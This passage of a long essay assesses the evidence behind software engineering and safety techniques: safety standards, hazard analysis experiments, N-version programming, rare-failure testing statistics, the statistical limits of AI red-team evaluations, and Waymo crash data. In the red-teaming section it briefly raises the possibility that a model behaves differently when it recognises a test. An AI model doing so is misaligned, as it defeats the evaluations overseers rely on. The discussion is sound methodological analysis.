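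Demirer and colleagues explain the decline by human bottlenecks, since people still have to review and release the code. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. Even if AI could write unlimited code, it would multiply the output of the next stage by at most

$$(1 - \theta)^{\sigma/(\sigma - 1)},$$

where $\theta$ is the weight of code in the next stage and $\sigma$ measures how easily code can replace human effort. They estimated $\sigma$ at 0.25. If code and human effort have equal weight, the limit is $0.5^{-1/3}$, or 1.26. This is a plausible mechanism, but they chose $\sigma$ to fit the decline, so the fit is not independent evidence for it. The sample for releases was also much smaller than for the other outcomes, so part of the decline may come from comparing different developers.

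### When project data are enough

Project data can settle questions about things that are easy to count, such as the length of programs in different languages, an example from Furia and colleagues, or the doubled workload of the reviewers. The data can also support a causal claim if the effect is large. A confounder that raises output by 50 per cent can't make a useless technique look as if it doubled output, however unevenly the confounder is distributed. But a similar confounder could easily produce the 17 per cent difference for C++, and adding another million commits would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

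Project data are much stronger evidence when they come from a natural experiment, in which an event outside the teams' control gives some of them a technique and not others, for reasons unrelated to how their projects would have turned out. The company's target does not qualify because it applied to everyone on the same day. Using release dates, He and colleagues also tried to measure the effect of new AI models. As a check, they added a made-up release in August 2025, when no model came out, and it seemed to help as much as the real ones. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) studied open-source projects after GitHub introduced its AI assistant, Copilot. No project chose that date, but a launch date is only informative if there are similar projects that the launch did not affect.

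A staggered rollout would give better evidence. Suppose a company has too few licences for everyone and gives a tool to half its offices in January and the rest in July. If the order is unrelated to how promising each office is, the later offices show what would have happened without the tool. Managers usually start with the most enthusiastic office, which spoils the comparison. Drawing the order by lot instead would add almost no cost and give them a controlled experiment on real work.

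## What evidence is there that safety techniques make systems safer?

Project records are least useful for judging safety, because most projects never have a serious accident, whatever techniques they use. Developers of flight computers or railway signals still have to choose techniques, and a safety standard usually determines much of their choice.

Standards of this kind grade software by the harm its failure could cause. Under the aircraft standard DO-178B, a program is at level A if its failure could be catastrophic, and at levels B, C and D if the failure could be hazardous, major or minor, respectively. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems in many industries, has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a target failure rate. A system that works continuously at SIL 4, the highest level, should fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours.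 The permitted rate is ten times higher at each level down.

Each level also comes with a set of techniques. At level A, for example, testers have to achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Suppose a train may leave only if its doors are closed and the signal is green. Three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false. Real programs contain thousands of decisions, so this testing takes a lot of work. Aircraft software developers write an estimated 3 to 12 lines of code a day at level A and 25 to 64 at level D.

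The name of a level therefore refers to both how rarely a system should fail and how its developers should work. The standards assume that developers who work in the prescribed way will achieve the prescribed failure rate.

### Does risk fall as the level rises?

*Software Safety* (McDermid, 2001) asks how much evidence can be found that risk really varies with level. It questions some of the assumptions behind the standards and considers replacing their lists of techniques with evidence about the finished product. *Software Safety Arguments* (Weaver, McDermid and Kelly) explains why it is so hard to establish whether risk varies with level. Investigators have trouble detecting software failures in accidents, companies keep their failure data confidential, and the required failure rates are too low to confirm by testing. Even after years of operation, often nobody can tell whether software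 has reached its intended level.

Counting faults doesn't show how safe a program is, because two programs with the same number of faults could differ enormously in risk. Adelard, a British safety consultancy, quotes McDermid and Kelly as writing in 2006 that about one fault per thousand lines is widely considered world class. At that density, a SIL 4 program of 100,000 lines has about 100 faults. To meet SIL 4, they must together cause a dangerous failure at most once in 100 million hours, so the average fault must do so at most once in 10 billion hours, or about 1.1 million years. This is possible because many faults are harmless and others are almost never triggered, as Adams found at IBM.

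In about 1996, Lloyd's Register and another company, Aerosystems, examined the level A and level B software of the C-130J, a military transport aircraft, by static analysis, which looks for faults in code without running it. Andy German later compared the two levels to judge how effective MC/DC was. Chapman (2019), *Thorough Test Suite?*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, quotes Dewi Daniels, who had helped with the analysis, as objecting that his team had to examine the code before anyone had tested it. According to a team leader, also quoted in that message, most of the code had not yet been through the verification process of DO-178B. Comparing such code can't show what MC/DC achieves.

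The anomaly counts, which ranged from 4 per thousand lines of code in the mission computer to 500 in the worst program, are also hard to interpret. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicles and "Hacking" Threats*, another discussion on the list, recalled that "anomalies" included everything from faults that affected flight safety to spelling mistakes in documents.

Railways now use thousands of pieces of signalling equipment that supposedly meet SIL 4, so engineers can begin to estimate how often this equipment fails dangerously. A low rate would show that the equipment is safe. To show that the SIL 4 techniques made it safe, engineers would also need to compare it with similar equipment developed to a lower SIL.

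The lists of techniques are mostly based on expert judgement. *Understanding safety engineering practice* (Osborne, Hawkins and colleagues, 2024) notes that the committee behind IEC 61508 based its objectives, requirements and techniques on its members' experience and opinions, not on an evaluation of data. Experience can show which errors a technique catches, but it is a poor basis for saying that one list of techniques makes a system ten times safer than another.

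### How much safety research tests its own advice?

Researchers could have supplied the data that the committees lacked. *The state of practice in system safety research evaluation* (Rae, Nicholson and Alexander, 2010) classifies two years of papers from a British conference on system safety. A few papers reported observations and evaluated them well. Far more offered unevaluated guidance, and most of those gave too little information for anyone to evaluate it later.

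Ten years later, Rae and Alexander wrote a manifesto for "reality-based" safety science with two colleagues. They wanted researchers to describe how safety work is really done before prescribing changes to it. They also criticised papers that present a new variant of an existing method and evaluate it only by arguing that it could have prevented a famous accident. Such an argument has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because an author who already knows what caused the accident can nearly always apply the method in a way that identifies the cause, whether or not the method would have helped people who did not know.

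These demands could stop new methods from getting started, because companies are reluctant to try a method without evidence, and researchers can't evaluate it in practice until a company tries it. Alexander (2023), in *Exemplar papers for Reality-Based Safety Engineering*, suggests a middle step. Researchers first illustrate a method on a small example, then validate it on a realistic problem away from a live project, and then evaluate it in real use. Good results from the middle step may persuade a company to allow the last one. Judging by the same report, the manifesto has not yet changed the field much. Alexander wanted to recommend a model paper for each kind of study, but he found so few in safety engineering that he often had to look elsewhere. He had no example of a paper that proposes a new method and makes suitably modest claims about it.

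Osborne and colleagues took up the manifesto's demand for description. They distinguish safety practice as desired, as required and as observed. A railway company may desire that no train ever moves with its doors open, and require its engineers to follow certain procedures to prevent it. What the engineers actually do may differ from both. A checklist could help if they skip a useful step, but not if the step is useless. The distinction also matters to anyone who tests a technique. If a technique would prevent half of all accidents, but only half of the teams that claim to use it carry it out properly, accidents among those teams would fall by only a quarter. A researcher who did not look at what the teams were doing would conclude that the technique was weak, when in fact many teams hardly used it.

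Osborne and colleagues think most attempts to improve safety practice have failed. They admit that the evidence for persistent problems is anecdotal, so this is still a hypothesis.

### Three ways of looking for hazards

Hazard analysis is easier to test than most safety techniques because analysts can work through a design in an afternoon. Fault tree analysis starts from a known hazard, such as a train door opening at speed, and works backwards through the combinations of events that could cause it. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists the ways each component, such as a door sensor, could fail and works out what would follow. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats the system as a set of control loops. The analyst works out when a command would be dangerous, such as opening the doors before the train has stopped, and then looks for ways this could happen,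 including some in which no component has failed.

Nancy Leveson compared STPA with the usual process for civil aircraft, using a wheel brake as the example, and found hazards that the usual process had missed. This is a useful case report, but Leveson developed STPA, so she was not a neutral judge. Earlier experiments mostly compared types of fault tree, and none had more than 27 participants.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared all three techniques in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, and knew of no earlier experiment that had done so. They randomly divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group used every technique once, each time on a different system: a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes or an aircraft's collision-avoidance system. Each technique was used once on each system.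 For each task, a group had two hours of training and two hours of work, and had to agree on a list of safety requirements for the software. The averages were as follows.

| Measure | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements reported | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of requirement types covered | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time taken (minutes) | 88 | 94 | 116 |

The student groups reported significantly more requirements with STPA than with FMEA or fault trees, but also took significantly longer. Per minute of work, STPA still produced roughly 10 per cent more requirements than FMEA and 45 per cent more than fault trees. The students found the three techniques about equally easy to understand and use.

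The evidence for STPA is weaker than these figures suggest. The 21 students worked in groups and produced only nine lists, three for each technique, so one unusually long list could shift an average considerably. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also called the first measure "recall", which normally means the share of all the relevant items that someone finds, but here the denominator was the total number of requirements that the students had reported with all three techniques. The three averages add up to 100 per cent, which suggests that a requirement on two lists counted twice. The measure therefore depends on the length of each list, and a group could raise its score by adding trivial requirements.

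The other measure may favour STPA too, because the classification of requirement types came partly from a book by Leveson. Fault trees were also at a disadvantage because they trace the causes of a hazard the analyst already knows about, so we would expect them to produce a short list. The experiment does support the modest claim that beginners with two hours of training can write down more requirements, and more varied ones, with STPA.

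### Does finding more hazards prevent more accidents?

A long list of hazards is a surrogate for safety. If $r_h$ is the number of accidents a year that hazard $h$ would cause, $q_h$ is the probability that the designers get rid of it once they know about it, and $s_h$ is the probability that somebody would have found it anyway, then a hazard analysis prevents on average

$$\sum_{h\ \text{found}} r_h \, q_h \, (1 - s_h)$$

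accidents a year. Counting hazards treats every term in this sum as equal.

Hazards can differ greatly in how often they would cause accidents. Suppose that doors opening at speed would cause an accident every ten years and that twenty other hazards would each cause one every thousand years. Suppose also that the designers remove every hazard they know about and that nobody else would have found any of these. A team that finds only the door hazard then prevents 0.1 accidents a year, five times as many as a team that finds only the other twenty, which prevents 0.02.

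Sometimes a safety requirement contributes to an accident. Jackson's *A Direct Path To Dependable Software* gives a simplified account of an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in 1993. Pilots use reverse thrust to slow down on the runway, but it is dangerous in the air, so the software blocked it unless sensors showed that the wheels were turning. An experiment that counted requirements would have given credit for this one. But on the wet runway the aircraft slid without its wheels turning, and the software blocked reverse thrust as its designers had required. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway.

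A better test would use older systems with known accidents. Researchers could give the original designs to analysts who do not know what went wrong, assign the techniques at random, and record which analysts find the causes of the accidents. These analysts could miss the causes, whereas an author who shows how a new method would have prevented a famous accident already knows them.

### Testing an assumption instead of counting accidents

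Some techniques depend on an assumption that researchers can test long before there are enough accidents to count. One is N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program independently. The system runs all the versions and acts on the majority's answer. If each of three versions fails on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, at least two will fail together on about

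$$3 \times 0.001^2 = 0.000003$$

of inputs, or three in a million. Engineers had already used pairs of programs to control the flaps of the Airbus A310 and railway signals in Sweden, though these systems compared two answers and moved to a safe state if they differed.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program for an imaginary anti-missile system. The program had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor, and it produced 241 results for each input. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version then had to pass 200 random tests, which were different for every version so that testing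 would not remove the same faults from all of them.

Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and checked the answers against those of another version that had already been through several million tests. Each input stood for an unusual event, so they estimated that the million inputs represented about twenty years of operation. The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of inputs.

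If version $i$ fails with probability $p_i$ and failures are independent, the probability that two or more versions fail on the same input is

$$P = 1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i) - \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \neq i} (1 - p_j) .$$

If the versions had failed independently at the rates seen in the experiment, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs in a million. The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many. The standard deviation under independence is about 11, so the result was about 100 standard deviations above the expected number. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

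The published counts also show how well voting would have worked. An average version failed on about 700 inputs in a million. If versions failed independently, a majority of three versions picked at random would fail on about one input in a million. In fact, a majority would have failed on about 37. Voting would have cut failures by a factor of about 19, which is a real benefit but far less than the factor of more than 600 expected under independence.

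The programmers had made similar mistakes without talking to each other. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, which will be 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Other programs failed on the same inputs because of different faults. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examined the faults in more detail and offered a model in which some inputs are harder to handle correctly and different programmers go wrong on them in different ways.

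Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and several of his former students objected that the experiment used a small problem, inadequate testing and a "casual" programming process. They argued that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study of six versions, they removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical.

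In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults was irrelevant, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. The UCLA researchers had published neither failure rates nor a test of independence for their six versions. Their 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. The 200 tests in Knight and Leveson's experiment were only an entry requirement, in addition to the students' own testing.

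The most convincing part of the reply concerns a separate experiment by a NASA group led by David Eckhardt, which included one of the critics, John Kelly. The experiment, described in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, used 20 versions from four universities and a process much like the one the critics favoured. The group also found that failures were not independent.

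The critics may still be right that a better process makes failures less dependent. Testing this would require assigning programmers to different processes and comparing how often their programs fail together. But Knight and Leveson concluded only that engineers cannot assume independence when they calculate the reliability of N-version programming, not that the technique doesn't work. One good counterexample is enough to support that conclusion, even if it involves students and a small program.

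Confirming that different versions of a program fail independently is much harder than refuting it. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the low failure rates that life-critical systems need. Two versions might fail together once in a hundred million hours, which is too rare to observe but still far too often for a flight computer.

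Language models have made programs cheap to write, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with generating many versions from one specification. Versions from the same model might share even more mistakes than versions by different students. Repeating the 1986 experiment with model-written programs would test this, and would now cost little.

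Researchers could test other safety techniques in the same way. If a standard requires MC/DC to expose faults that simpler testing misses, they can plant faults in programs and count how many each kind of testing finds. If a company relies on two analysts to catch each other's oversights, it can check whether they overlook the same hazards. A bad result would reduce how much safety an engineer may claim from a technique, though the technique could still help, as voting does.

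### Evidence about the process and evidence about the product

Defenders of prescribed processes can point to the excellent record of software in civil aircraft. If certified software failed as often as ordinary software does, people would have noticed. The record is therefore strong evidence for the whole arrangement, which combines DO-178B with backup systems, trained pilots, strict regulators and careful developers. Regulators also have reason to be cautious about dropping any part of it, because nobody knows which parts matter and removing one could endanger passengers.

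But safety culture may explain much of the record, as the National Research Council pointed out. Certification has also failed badly elsewhere. In Panama in 2001, patients died of overdoses from a radiotherapy machine with poorly engineered software, although the US Food and Drug Administration had certified the machine.

The council instead recommended direct evidence about the product, in the form of a dependability case. Jackson, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, develops this idea, arguing that developers should start from the system's critical properties, such as that no patient ever receives an excessive dose. An outsider should be able to check the argument that the system has these properties with much less effort than it took to construct, and without using intuition to fill gaps. The properties should describe the world and not just signals inside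 the machine. If the Airbus designers had written "on the ground" instead of "wheels turning", somebody might have questioned whether the two were the same.

His main reason, like the council's, is that the evidence for techniques is poor. American researchers can compare the safety of different car designs because the government records every fatal road accident. These accidents killed about 40,000 people a year when he wrote. No agency kept such records of deaths caused by software. Studies had yet to show that MC/DC was worth its high cost. Direct evidence also lets developers concentrate on the few properties that matter most, whereas a standard may make them apply the same techniques everywhere.

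This argument is persuasive, but evidence about the process, which Weaver and colleagues call "backing" evidence, is still necessary. Suppose a train's braking command must never arrive late. An analysis of the longest time the program can take is direct evidence that it won't. But the analysis is worthless if the analysts were incompetent or examined a different version of the program from the one on the train, and only records of how people worked can rule this out. The analysis may also depend on a tool, which requires evidence that the tool works.

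Direct evidence also leaves open whether a company has met its legal duty to reduce risk. British safety law generally requires companies to keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable", so they must take any further precaution unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. McDermid concluded that applying this principle to software is fundamentally difficult, and that neither prescribed processes nor evidence about the product can readily resolve the difficulties. A company that proved its signalling software meets every stated requirement might still have to justify leaving out one more technique, and to do that it would need to know how much the technique would have reduced the risk.

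## How much testing does a claim about rare failures need?

The most direct way to find out how often a system fails is to run it and count the failures. If failures are rare, the count will often be zero, and engineers have to decide how much they can conclude from that.

Suppose that a system fails with probability $p$ on each trial and that the trials are independent. The probability of seeing no failure in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is the value of $p$ that makes this probability 5 per cent, since any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time:

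$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could therefore still be 1 per cent. The same rule works for continuous running, with hours in place of trials.

Some equipment in civil aircraft must have fewer than one catastrophic failure per thousand million hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. By the zero-failure bound, demonstrating this rate would take about three thousand million hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. Ten thousand copies running side by side would need 34 years. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement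 by more than half.

Systems that act only on demand, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown, are easier to test than those that run continuously. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table from IEC 61508 that shows how much operation without failure each integrity level requires. At the strict end of the highest level, a continuous system needs 3 billion hours, while an on-demand system needs only 300,000 demands.

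Developers who fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement still need a lot of testing to support a claim about rare failures. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them helps less. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the estimated time to the next failure grew 3.6-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, extrapolated the trend in six experimental programs to a failure probability of one in a thousand million per ten-hour flight. Finding the last fault that had to be removed to reach that level would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

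They did find an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs. If a system receives one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, a system failing at the required rate would show its first failure after only 1.3 years of testing on average. Flight controls, however, receive ten or more inputs a second. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a 2011 retrospective in a newsletter for safety engineers, Littlewood and Strigini noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts are then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the answers is correct.

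### What earlier evidence can add

The zero-failure bound ignores everything engineers know about a system before they test it. Littlewood and Strigini included such knowledge with a Bayesian model. In its simplest form, the probability that a system will run for another $t$ hours, after $t_0$ hours without failure, is

$$\frac{b + t_0}{b + t_0 + t} ,$$

where $b$ represents the engineer's confidence before the test. This probability is one half when $t = b + t_0$, so $b + t_0$ is the median time to the next failure. An engineer with no prior knowledge has $b = 0$ and should give even odds, after 1,000 clean hours, that the system will last another 1,000. To justify a median of a million hours after the same test, $b$ must be 999,000. The engineer must have been almost equally confident before the test began.

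A developer's record can rarely justify such confidence. If all $n$ of a developer's earlier products were successful, and we know nothing else about the developer, the probability that the next one will be successful is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes, there is still a one in twelve chance that the next product will fall short. A product counts as successful here only if it achieved the extreme reliability in question, which nobody can normally confirm.

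A mathematical proof is stronger evidence, but the proof or the specification behind it may be wrong. Suppose an engineer is 99 per cent sure that a proved program has no faults, and thinks that a faulty version would fail once in a million hours. The average failure rate is then one failure in 100 million hours, ten times too high for the aircraft requirement. A test of 100,000 hours would hardly help, because even the faulty version would pass it nine times out of ten.

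Prior evidence is much more useful when the requirement is modest. Strigini and Fenton (1996), in *Rigorously assessing software reliability and safety*, give an invented example of software that may fail at most once in 10,000 demands. For a developer with a mediocre record, the risk that the software misses this target starts at 21 per cent and falls to 5 per cent after it passes 10,000 tests. For a developer with a better record, the same tests reduce the risk from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. But the record has to consist of measured reliability, and Strigini and Fenton knew of only two organisations that even claimed to have a repeatable process and measurements showing that its products were highly reliable.

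Littlewood and Strigini have never set a single numerical limit on what engineers can demonstrate, since a protection system with a few lines of code differs greatly from a national air traffic network. They criticised aviation certifiers for requiring very low failure rates and then accepting evidence of good practice that cannot show those rates have been achieved. Where possible, it is better to design the whole installation so that it does not depend on nearly perfect software. Under British nuclear guidelines of the time, for example, nobody could assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed more protection also had to have separate safety mechanisms.

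### Comparing two techniques

It takes even more testing to show that one technique leads to fewer failures than another. To distinguish failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent significance level, a researcher needs about

$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

trials for each technique. If the rates are 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, $n$ is about 47,000. The researcher would expect to see 47 failures with one technique and about 24 with the other. By contrast, 3,000 clean trials are enough to show that a single system fails less than 0.1 per cent of the time.

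Detecting that a technique halves a small failure rate $p$ generally takes about $47/p$ trials per technique, roughly 16 times the $3/p$ needed for the zero-failure bound. For aircraft equipment that fails once in a billion hours, that means more than five million years of running for each technique.

Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments can show which of two techniques is better, such as formal verification or running several versions of a program, but only for systems of low or moderate reliability. For life-critical systems, engineers have to extrapolate from those experiments or rely on other arguments. Extrapolation is risky because the techniques may remove different faults. A technique that removes many common faults could do better in every feasible experiment and still be worse at removing the rare faults that remain in a very reliable system.

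### Rare harmful outputs from AI models

AI laboratories face the same problem when they test whether a language model will give harmful answers. In red teaming, testers try to provoke such answers, often with a fixed set of prompts. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from APIsec Research Labs, Kaur (2026) calculates how much evidence the results provide. The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur admits, so readers can check it.

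AdvBench, a widely used public test, has 520 prompts. Suppose that a model gives a harmful answer to either 0.1 per cent of such prompts or 0.05 per cent, and that we want to know which. The likelihood ratio of a clean result, for the higher rate against the lower, is

$$\left(\frac{1 - 0.001}{1 - 0.0005}\right)^{520} \approx 0.77 .$$

If the two rates seemed equally probable before the test, the probability of the higher one falls only from 50 to 44 per cent. One harmful answer has a likelihood ratio of 1.54 and raises that probability from 50 to 61 per cent. Neither result is strong evidence, but the harmful answer is stronger.

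With rates of 1 and 0.5 per cent, a clean result is good evidence for the lower rate, favouring it by about 14 to 1 (a likelihood ratio of 0.07). Kaur emphasises that a clean result now outweighs a single harmful answer, but this could mislead, because both results now favour the lower rate. At a rate of 1 per cent we would expect about five harmful answers, so seeing only one favours the lower rate by about 7 to 1.

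For a clean result to reach a likelihood ratio of $\tau$, when the higher rate is $p$ and the lower one is $rp$, a laboratory needs about

$$n \approx \frac{-\ln \tau}{p(1-r)}$$

prompts. Kaur's figures for a lower rate that is half the higher one are as follows.

| Effect of a clean result on the odds of the higher rate | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divides them by 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
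| Divides them by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Divides them by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The same formula gives the lowest rate at which a test of limited size is useful. If a laboratory can run at most 100,000 prompts and wants a clean result to at least halve the odds, that rate is about 1.4 in 100,000. Far below it, a clean result is almost no evidence. At one in a million, 100,000 clean answers have a likelihood ratio of 0.95. One in a million would still be a serious rate for a popular model, since 100 million such requests would produce about 100 harmful answers. Choosing a different lower rate for the comparison makes little difference. Even comparing against a model that never gives a harmful answer would only halve the number of prompts needed, which does not help much when the laboratory needs millions.

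A test with fewer prompts than needed still gives an upper limit on the failure rate if it finds no failures. If none of 520 prompts produces a harmful answer, the rate is below about one in 174, with 95 per cent confidence. A laboratory can honestly report this limit, but it is of little use if the worrying rate is one in 10,000.

Better tests can achieve more than longer ones. Let $q_1$ be the probability that a test provokes harmful output from a dangerous model, and $q_0$ the probability that it does so from an acceptable one. The likelihood ratio of $n$ clean tests is then

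$$\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n .$$

Suppose a skilled team that adapts its attack as it goes would succeed against 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. Matching that evidence with a fixed list would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure, if dangerous models fail on 0.1 per cent of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05 per cent. But if the team would also succeed against 85 per cent of acceptable models, its failure has a likelihood ratio of only 0.67, and even five separate failures would be slightly weaker evidence than one failure by the first team. Readers of laboratory reports therefore need to know how often attacks succeed and also how often the same team would succeed against dangerous and acceptable models.

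These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements. To measure $q_1$, a laboratory has to try its procedure on models known to be dangerous. Measuring $q_0$ is harder still, because it requires models known to be acceptable. The team's whole campaign counts as one trial, even if the team sends a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones.

### Where the assumptions fail

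All these calculations assume that the trials are independent. Prompts in a test set are often variations on a few templates, so a model that refuses one prompt will probably refuse others from the same template. If the $n$ prompts come in groups of $m$ and the correlation within a group is $\rho$, the test is roughly as informative as $n/[1+(m-1)\rho]$ independent prompts. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts would count as about 150, and the upper limit after a test with no failures would rise from about 0.6 to 2 per cent.

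In ordinary software, trials can depend on each other because the program stores information between runs. Daniels and Tudor give the example of a counter that can go no higher than 65,535. The program runs correctly 65,535 times and then fails. For the same reason, a million copies running for an hour each are not equivalent to one copy running for a million hours. Daniels and Tudor regard such cases as grounds for distrusting failure statistics for software in general, but this goes too far because engineers can sometimes choose a better trial. If a flight computer restarts before every flight, a whole flight from start-up to landing is a more plausible independent trial than a single calculation.

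The second assumption is that test inputs resemble those the system will meet in use. A program that mishandles 29 February could have run perfectly for 35,040 hours from 1 March 2016, then failed on 29 February 2020. Kaur compared two sets of red-team prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found, on one measure, that the prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The prompts may still be good tests of deliberate attacks, which may not look like ordinary queries either. But a low failure rate on the prompts doesn't put an upper limit on the failure rate in use unless there is some reason to connect the two. The rates may also differ if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

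Finally, the system must stay the same. If testers see ten failures in 10,000 hours and fix all the faults responsible, they cannot count those hours as failure-free, because other faults probably remain and a fix can introduce a new one. Strictly, every change restarts the count unless the developers can show that it could not affect the result. A laboratory that updates its model every few months may never build up a long test record for any version.

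### Driverless cars

Road traffic offers far more exposure than most safety-critical systems. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so by the zero-failure bound the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. Measuring a similar death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate was no worse.

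A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, objected that nobody would build an autonomous car without precautions that justify some confidence beforehand. The contributor and colleagues had calculated how much that confidence increases with driving. They still found strong claims hard to prove, and their results depended heavily on the confidence they started with.

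By June 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with a benchmark for human drivers. The approximate intervals below are based on the number of Waymo crashes in each row (roughly 183, 80 and 3) and treat the benchmark as exact.

| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
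|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

Waymo did this analysis itself and has an interest in the result, but the analysis uses crash reports that the US road-safety regulator requires and publishes, so others can repeat the comparison. Waymo built the benchmark from police records of passenger vehicles in the same cities, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most. It also raised the injury-crash rate for human drivers to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. That correction is uncertain, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent. An error in the benchmark could explain the whole difference only if the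 benchmark were more than five times too high.

The evidence that Waymo's taxis have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on these streets is therefore strong. It does not show which of Waymo's techniques caused the reduction, and the system has presumably changed many times over those miles. The reduction also varies by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96 per cent less frequent than the benchmark, but rear-end injury crashes were only 48 per cent less frequent. Most importantly, these figures became available only after the taxis were on the road, so Waymo had to rely on other evidence when it decided to release the taxis.

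Individual cities still have little data on the most severe crashes. In Atlanta, Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles without a crash that caused serious injury or death, which its page lists as a 100 per cent reduction. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes on average over that distance, and would have had none about 15 per cent of the time. The zero-failure bound for Atlanta is 0.35 crashes per million miles, which is higher than the human benchmark of 0.22.

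Deaths are rarer still, and the comparison counts them together with serious injuries. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record of no deaths would only just suggest that the taxis were no worse than average. The national rate also includes motorways and motorcycles, so it may not be the right benchmark for city taxis. If the taxis' death rate were half the national rate, it would take about 2.4 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Waymo has said that its taxis now drive more than 4 million miles a week, and at that pace they would need about another ten years.

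## How should two methods for learned systems be compared?

A learned system gets its behaviour mainly from training on data, not from written rules. Testing a language model on thousands of prompts shows how that model behaves. A second model trained by the same method would behave somewhat differently, because training involves random choices. A claim that one training method is safer than another covers all the models the two methods could produce, so testing it requires several models from each method.

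Suppose a laboratory trains one model with method A and another with method B, and tests each on 10,000 prompts. The first gives harmful answers to 4 per cent of them and the second to 3 per cent. If the prompts were the only source of chance, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.04 \times 0.96}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.03 \times 0.97}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0026,$$

or 0.26 percentage points. The gap of 1 point is about 3.8 times as large, and chance alone would produce such a gap only about once in 8,000 comparisons.

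This is strong evidence that the second model is safer than the first on prompts like these, but it is much weaker evidence about the methods. Suppose the rate of harmful answers varies from one training run to the next with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 1 point. With $k$ runs per method, $n$ new prompts for each run and an average rate of $p$, the variance of the measured difference is about

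$$\frac{2}{k}\left(\sigma^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\right).$$

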